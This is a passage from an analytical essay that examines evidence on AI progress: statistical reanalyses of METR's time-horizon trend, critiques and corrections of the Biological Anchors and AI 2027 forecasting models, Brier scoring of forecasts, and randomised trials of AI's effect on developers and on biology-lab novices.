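### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

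They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They also built a fuller model using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Their version allows results to be correlated across related tasks and across repeated runs of the same task. If runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would agree in about 60% of cases. They agreed in 83%, so repeated runs add less information than the same number of independent runs would.

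Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose almost steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on held-out data. They split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, rotating through all five. Both new models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems,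 the methods gave nearly the same success curves.

*BRIDGE* (2026), another item-response analysis of METR data, found a straight-line relationship between the time humans take on a task and its difficulty, with time accounting for 81% of the variation in difficulty. The two results are compatible, since a line can fit well across tasks from seconds to many hours and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

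The flat stretch changes the history of the chart more than it changes the latest points. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn about extending it. Nobody knows whether the straight line will continue for tasks that take people several days or weeks, and there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond the tasks that METR has timed.

### Errors in the human times

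METR's calculation also treats the time each task takes a human as if it were known exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, checked how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the trend. The code was written almost entirely by AI and published for others to check.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

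If every recorded time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor as well. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

A factor of 2.3 is only about 1.2 doublings, which is about 4.3 months at 3.6 months per doubling. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would have been more than eight months. The table converts several of the uncertainties in the same way.

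| Source of the difference | Change in horizon | Doublings | Months at the current pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's modelling correction, at most | 20% lower | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 0.4–0.6 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 80% success instead of 50%, with a slope of 0.6 | 5 times | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Bottom to top of the Opus 4.6 interval | 12 times | 3.6 | 13 |

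Fairly large errors in the time horizons are therefore acceptable for estimating roughly when AI will complete month-long software tasks, provided the trend continues, but not for deciding whether to trust today's model with a four-hour task.

The slope could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks. Suppose the measured horizon doubled ten times, but the recorded times for the hardest tasks were half what they should have been. The real growth would be eleven doublings, and the doubling time would be about 3.3 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the published data and asked METR for more data.

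A stable past trend is also weak evidence about future growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves fitted about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That comparison can't rule out every curve that has looked exponential so far.

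### Comparing the chart with work inside AI companies

METR's tasks are tidy and software can mark them, so the trend may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is huge, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. Naam estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam concludes that extrapolations of METR's chart, and scenarios such as AI 2027 that project similar growth, badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

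Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall but remain large, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current pace.

Naam also derived the horizons on the METR side of the comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements. The comparison uses an 80% success rate, where METR's curve is less reliable. According to Moss's title, METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

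METR and the companies may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the code they are working on. Its own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks from maintaining METR's software, according to Lewis (2026), in *General capability*. If the companies' figures reflect how long an experienced employee would take, a 12-minute task inside OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors two hours. That difference alone could reduce the ratio from 33 to about 3.

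Some tasks at work may also be impossible as given, perhaps because the instructions omit something essential. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the same slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. Naam's essay addresses impossible tasks in a list of objections.

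So the ratios are not a fair comparison, and the true ratio could be far smaller than 33. They are still good evidence against reading METR's horizons as the length of job an employer can hand to an AI system, a reading METR also rejects.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to explain away. OpenAI's internal horizon reportedly grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Differences in how the two sides count human time would affect the June and October figures equally, so they can't explain the slow growth. Employees may have handed over harder work as the models improved, which would keep the measured success rate down. The period is also short, since the trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling in four months. Another year of company data, with a fixed set of tasks, would be much more informative.

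### Does AI capability have a scale?

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, requires an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount of change. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, but scores on a mathematics test do not. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not 50% better.

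Lewis tests METR's horizons by comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability rises in proportion to the horizon, the 426-minute increase was a greater advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd for a minor version change, though he concedes that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that the estimate of its horizon is very uncertain.

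On a logarithmic scale the same step is about 1.3 doublings, which seems much more ordinary. The logarithm of the horizon also tracks the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each doubling corresponding to about six percentage points. The same results can therefore appear as steady progress in test scores or as exponential growth in hours. Lewis suggests that the exponential may arise because human completion times rise steeply as tasks get harder. Few people would call a doctoral student hundreds of times more capable than a beginner for solving in an hour a problem that would take the beginner weeks of study.

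The objection is convincing against claims that AI has become "ten times more capable", but weaker against predictions about particular tasks. If the trend implies that models will complete half of METR's 30-hour tasks by a certain month, anyone with the tasks can check that prediction without deciding how capability should be measured.

METR's published caveats only partly answer Lewis. Its warnings about ordinary jobs limit what the horizon applies to, but they do not show that equal steps on the chart are equal gains in capability. The good fit of an exponential does not show this either, because the curve is fitted to hours, and Lewis disputes whether hours are the right unit.

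Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's shortest tasks come from a set of single-step software actions, and most of the others come from a set of longer projects. Progress seems to speed up at about the point where models move from the first set to the second. If the longer tasks separate strong and weak models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration at that point. New reasoning benchmarks arrived at around the same time and could have distorted the Epoch Capabilities Index in the same way. If so, the agreement between the two measures would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

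Epoch AI found the acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. Lewis thinks this fits his explanation, because WeirdML is a single test that did not change partway through. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not recently trained their models for WeirdML's format, which gives models no external tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the published scores are not enough to choose between the two explanations.

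### The data outsiders still lacked

Most of this checking was possible because METR published its results. Two academics and several forum writers, some apparently unpaid, found that the estimate of the past doubling time is fairly reliable but the estimates of individual models' horizons are not. They also found a flat stretch that METR's headline method had missed. METR had tried splines too, but it fitted a separate one for each model, and these did no better than the simpler curve. Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions by using one shared curve for all the models.

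But reanalysis cannot supply measurements that nobody made or released. To test whether stronger professionals did the harder tasks, ErnestScribbler needs records that link each attempt to the person's skill. Nguyen and Fithian's method would work better with measured times for the 29% of tasks that lack them. Extending the chart requires many more long tasks, and timing humans on those is expensive. METR also keeps some tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking whether they are sound.

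To make the comparison with real work, outsiders would need the companies' task descriptions, their success rates by task length and how they estimated the time humans would take. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less of this than OpenAI. METR has examined evidence inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

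## Testing forecasting models and scoring their predictions

METR's chart records what AI systems have already done. Forecasters estimate when AI systems will do something they can't do yet by feeding such trends into a model, along with numbers that nobody has measured. Outsiders can test the model immediately by reading its code and changing its inputs, but they can't test its predictions until some of them come due.

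### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report centred its forecast for AGI on the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computation training one might take, and then how soon a developer could afford that much. The computation estimate was an average of several guesses, some based on the computation a human brain does and one on the computation all animal brains did over the course of evolution. The timing estimate depended on how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast spending would rise and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result.

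The biological guesses, which critics found strange, affected the forecast date less than the growth rates did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. Relying on only one end of the range does move the date by decades, as the RAND review pointed out. Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation, the amount available adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox compared this with Epoch AI's measurements and found that the real figure was 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

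Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for a harder goal, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main one. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, noticed that the evidence for her estimate was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the true rate was higher and warned that fixed values for such inputs made the model overconfident. When Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 update of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. A reviewer with a month to spare in 2020 would have done best to spend it all on algorithmic progress.

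### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

They supported the scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extends METR's time horizon at 80% success. It starts at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and stops at the horizon that a forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, a co-author, chose a horizon of 10 years, while another forecaster chose 1.5 months.

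Lifland put 45% of the probability on a curve that grows faster than an exponential because each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore finish by about the start of 2029, when the horizon becomes infinite.

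The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | Unlimited | Never | 45 |

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80, which puts their dates 28 months apart on the exponential curve but only eight months apart on the faster one. The date depends mostly on the initial doubling time of 4.5 months and the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead, the faster curve would reach its limit after 90 months, and at 20% it would do so after 22.5 months.

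In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal complained, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, that AI 2027 treated the 10% as certain and hardly explained it. A Reddit user had also set the model's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a full reply published in December, points out that an AI with a nanosecond horizon would be much less capable, so its first doubling should also take much longer. With that change, the whole curve moves later. This answers the nanosecond example well, but the forecast still depends just as much on the two numbers.

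The reply also defends faster-than-exponential growth, on two grounds. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach. Long tasks also rely on skills that carry over from one task to another, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so the later doublings should be easier. titotal doubts this, partly because AI companies have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones to train on.

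The infinite-horizon argument implies that growth must eventually speed up if AI gets that far, but it doesn't show when. Lifland tried to estimate the rate by judging how hard different doublings were before working out what those judgments implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at the first rate and 15 months at the second, so one person's careful guesses led to dates about four years apart.

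### Running the model backwards

A growth model should also reproduce the past when run backward. The model was published without this test. When titotal ran it, the faster curve missed METR's historical data badly, while the supposedly exponential curve came closer.

The model also assumes that better AI speeds up AI research, which makes even the "exponential" version grow faster than an exponential. Applied to past years, this part of the model implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated AI's contribution over that period at only 3% to 30%.

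The cause was a bug in how the code increased the speed of research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Fixing it moved the median date back by nine months. It also made the faster curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. AI Futures Project says the faster curve's close fit was luck, since nobody had designed it to fit the past.

How closely a model should match the past is still disputed. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that it sometimes demands too close a match. Like Moss, titotal found that curves with very different futures can fit METR's data about equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove a curve right. A bad fit can still expose a mistake, and here it exposed one that changed the forecast by nine months.

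### Differences between the code and its description

The forecasters preferred a more complicated version of the model. It starts with the date when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and then adds time for the gaps between a benchmark and real work. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, that put this date between early 2026 and early 2027.

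The code used a range that each forecaster had entered by hand, not the curve. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called the write-up false, then apologised after finding the ranges in one of its tables. The authors agreed they should have explained more clearly that they had adjusted the fit by judgement.

The forecasters stood by their assumption that AI scores would level off at 2.0, well above the best human score of about 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising already. titotal didn't believe that either, and offered it as evidence that the data could not determine the ceiling. The best score then rose from about 0.6 to 1.13 during 2025, so the forecasters were right to reject the low ceiling, though AI had still not reached the human level that their model uses as its starting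 point.

titotal also examined a graph that members of the team had shared widely, with one smooth curve running through METR's data and on into 2027. The model had not produced it. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, where the model used 10%, and the original version showed the newest system's horizon as 30 minutes when it should have been 15. Lifland then ran the model, kept the runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, and agreed that the graph did not represent them. By then, team members had already pointed to a new AI system landing near the curve as weak evidence for the forecast.

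### What the authors changed

AI Futures Project paid $500 to titotal, who had done the work in spare time, and $500 to Peter Johnson, who had found other problems. The corrections, together with a few smaller improvements by the team, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version of the model. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. For $1,000, the project learned that its median was more than two years too early by its own assumptions.

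The team later built a new model and has since moved closer to titotal's view of the old method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They say it is unclear how long a horizon AI would need to automate coding, and that people who disagree about the shape of the curve can get vastly different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

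AI Futures Project and titotal still disagree about what such models are for. titotal wants a model to have strong theory or a good match with data before anyone bases life decisions on it, and has seen people make such decisions because of AI 2027. AI Futures Project replies that people have to decide anyway. It argues that someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on how soon AI will change the profession, and that a flawed model plus intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar position. It praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions too confident.

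This defence works only if the model adds something to the authors' intuition. A commenter on the critique suspected that the authors had tuned the inputs until the results matched their beliefs. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, had probably done so to some extent, and considered the number of adjustable inputs a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said that the modelling had changed his own dates and Kokotajlo's, so it did more than restate their beliefs. Still, for anyone who already trusts the authors' intuition, the model's agreement with it is not independent evidence.

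### How to score a probability

A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so scoring it requires a rule. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 60% to an event, and it happens. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

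Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by rounding down to zero. The score also depends on more than calibration. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.25. A forecaster who can predict which days will be wet will score better.

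A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. If each event in a series has a 30% chance, a forecaster who always says 10% is worse than one who always says 30%, but gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time. It takes about 84 independent questions before the expected gap between their average scores is twice its standard error. Questions about AI are seldom independent, because a year of unexpectedly fast progress affects most of them at once.

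### How forecasters have done on AI

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts in AI and other risks and superforecasters with strong records on other questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Thirty-eight questions are too few to reveal a modest difference in skill, so this result is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. The shared underestimation is more informative because averaging the groups' forecasts would not have removed it.

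Forecasters predicted AI benchmark results more accurately in a survey for 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 for *AI 2025 Forecasts*. They found respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives the final results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

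| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
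| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks excellent partly because OpenAI announced o3's high score on that benchmark while the survey was open. By the end of December, o3 had already passed the median forecast from before the announcement. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers. They got close partly by trusting a score that the public version of o3 later failed to reproduce.

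Forecasts of benchmark scores have to account for flaws in the benchmark, which may partly explain the miss on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. A month later, OpenAI's audit found bad tests in at least 16% of the tasks, so a score of 88% may have been unreachable without memorised answers or lucky guesses.

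Respondents made their largest proportional error on public concern about technology, which they overestimated about threefold. Epoch AI found their underestimate of revenue more striking. Many assumed that revenue would grow twofold or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey made this underestimate worse by giving respondents an outdated revenue figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. It also gave an outdated starting value for Cybench, because the survey's makers did not know that a US government test had already recorded a score of 45%.

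Forecasters also answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final results count all three as having happened, and OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. But OpenAI had rewritten its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues had said they would be unable to resolve the weapons question. Without that question the average is 0.14, which is fairly good, so whether these forecasters appear to have had any skill depends on the decision to count it.

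The organisers are running a 2026 survey with a new question about how much AI speeds up work, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects longer-range forecasts. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and independently developing cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) objects to the wording behind these figures. Respondents were asked which of three scenarios would best match reality. If AI outperforms every human programmer by 2030 but cures nothing, "rapid" could still be the best match, although much of that scenario would not have happened. The chance of the whole scenario must therefore be lower than 23%. According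 to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to correct the description. The comment also raises the possibility that the answers are not probabilities at all.

### AI Futures grades its own scenario

AI 2027 contained many concrete predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, scored those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and with more data in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

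The scenario's errors went both ways. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for making predictions that could fail and publishing a grade below 100%. But people who grade their own predictions also choose the grading method. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 65%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both of these higher figures and chose the less flattering 65%.

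They had a harder choice of baseline for time horizons. Progress was at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical run of their model that matches the scenario's dates, but at 0.66 times when measured against the faulty graph that titotal had criticised. The first comparison tests the model, but an outside grader might well have preferred the second because it tests what the public saw.

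The forecasters' dates have also moved a lot. In April 2026 Kokotajlo (2026) brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The whole team made a larger change in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

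The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The team calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times, in which case the August forecast would score much better.

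The team quickly admitted that its model had been wrong and looked for the reason. But the team has now forecast a superhuman coder, an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher, each with its own definition, using different methods. A scorer therefore can't tell whether the forecasts are converging just by comparing the dates. Someone would have to estimate what each version of the model implied for the same milestone.

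### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

Even a long, honest record of forecasts on one-year questions might not show who is right about AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Many forecasters who disagree about AGI agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean for real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

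Cotra's record is another reason for caution. She came third of the 421 respondents in the survey, yet the date she gave in Biological Anchors now looks decades too late. One person's results prove little, and she had four more years of experience by the time of the survey. She also found, in a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that her one-year forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which is arguably closer to what people want to know.

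Questions about revenue, productivity and jobs over two to five years would test forecasters better than questions about next year's benchmark scores, because the answers depend more on how useful AI is in practice, though they take longer to resolve. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions would help show who understands how benchmark performance translates into real work, but it would not settle who is right about AGI.

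Forecasts can also change what happens. Forecasting an early date may lead investors to pay for more computing power, which could help make the forecast come true, or lead governments to slow development, which would make it look wrong. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and in the same post they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments or companies took that advice, the forecast could never be scored as written, because its assumption would not hold.

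Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their dates would change under different policies and levels of investment. A forecaster could then give one date if there is a pause and another if there isn't. This would be more useful to a government deciding whether to act, and it would make scoring less ambiguous. But only one of those scenarios will happen, so nobody will be able to check the date given for the other.

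## Controlled experiments and machine-checked proofs

Scoring a forecast means waiting for the event. But outsiders can use experiments to test some other claims within months, including the claim that AI makes people faster or more capable at their work. Benchmark scores are weak evidence for that claim because they don't measure people using the model to do their jobs. Users' own accounts are also weak evidence because people seldom do the same job both with and without AI.

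### Programmers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested the claim about speed with a randomised controlled trial, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

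If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it on the tasks where they expected it to help. Comparing completion times would then have mixed up the effect of AI with differences between the tasks. Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI and those done without it alike on average.

The table includes METR's later trial. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

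| Group and measure | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, forecast before the trial | −24% | |
| Original 16, belief after the trial | −20% | |
| Original 16, measured February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, measured from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, measured from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In an early 2025 trial with 16 developers working on code they knew well, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. But even if AI slowed them down by only 2%, they misjudged its effect by 22 percentage points. The trial is therefore better evidence against relying on self-reports than evidence of how much AI slows developers down. The sample was also small, and developers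 new to the code might have gained more from AI.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February but warned that they were unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said in a survey that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

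Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. METR thinks its new estimates probably understate the benefit for this reason. The time per task has also become harder to measure, since developers often work on something else while an AI agent is running.

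METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up materially. That is plausible, but METR relied partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence its first trial had discredited. The refusals to work without AI are somewhat stronger evidence, because people gave up paid work, but they may simply have found working without it unpleasant.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but keen AI users might still refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

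Cheaper sources of evidence are available in the meantime. In a survey also run by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results do not contradict each other, because the participants were mostly different people and the survey figure is for value, not speed. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

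Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the code of OpenAI's public Codex software. By these estimates, one person produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of working days. This method needs no volunteers, but it depends on the models' guesses, and engineers may write code with AI that they would not have bothered to write by hand.

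Researchers can also test a model by giving it a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, and governments worry that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic,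 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

The participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to figure out how to do each task themselves. The researchers registered their main outcome measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

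The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

The trial cannot show that the models were useless. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

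The partial results favoured AI. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have given no help or doubled the success rate, but it probably did not triple it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

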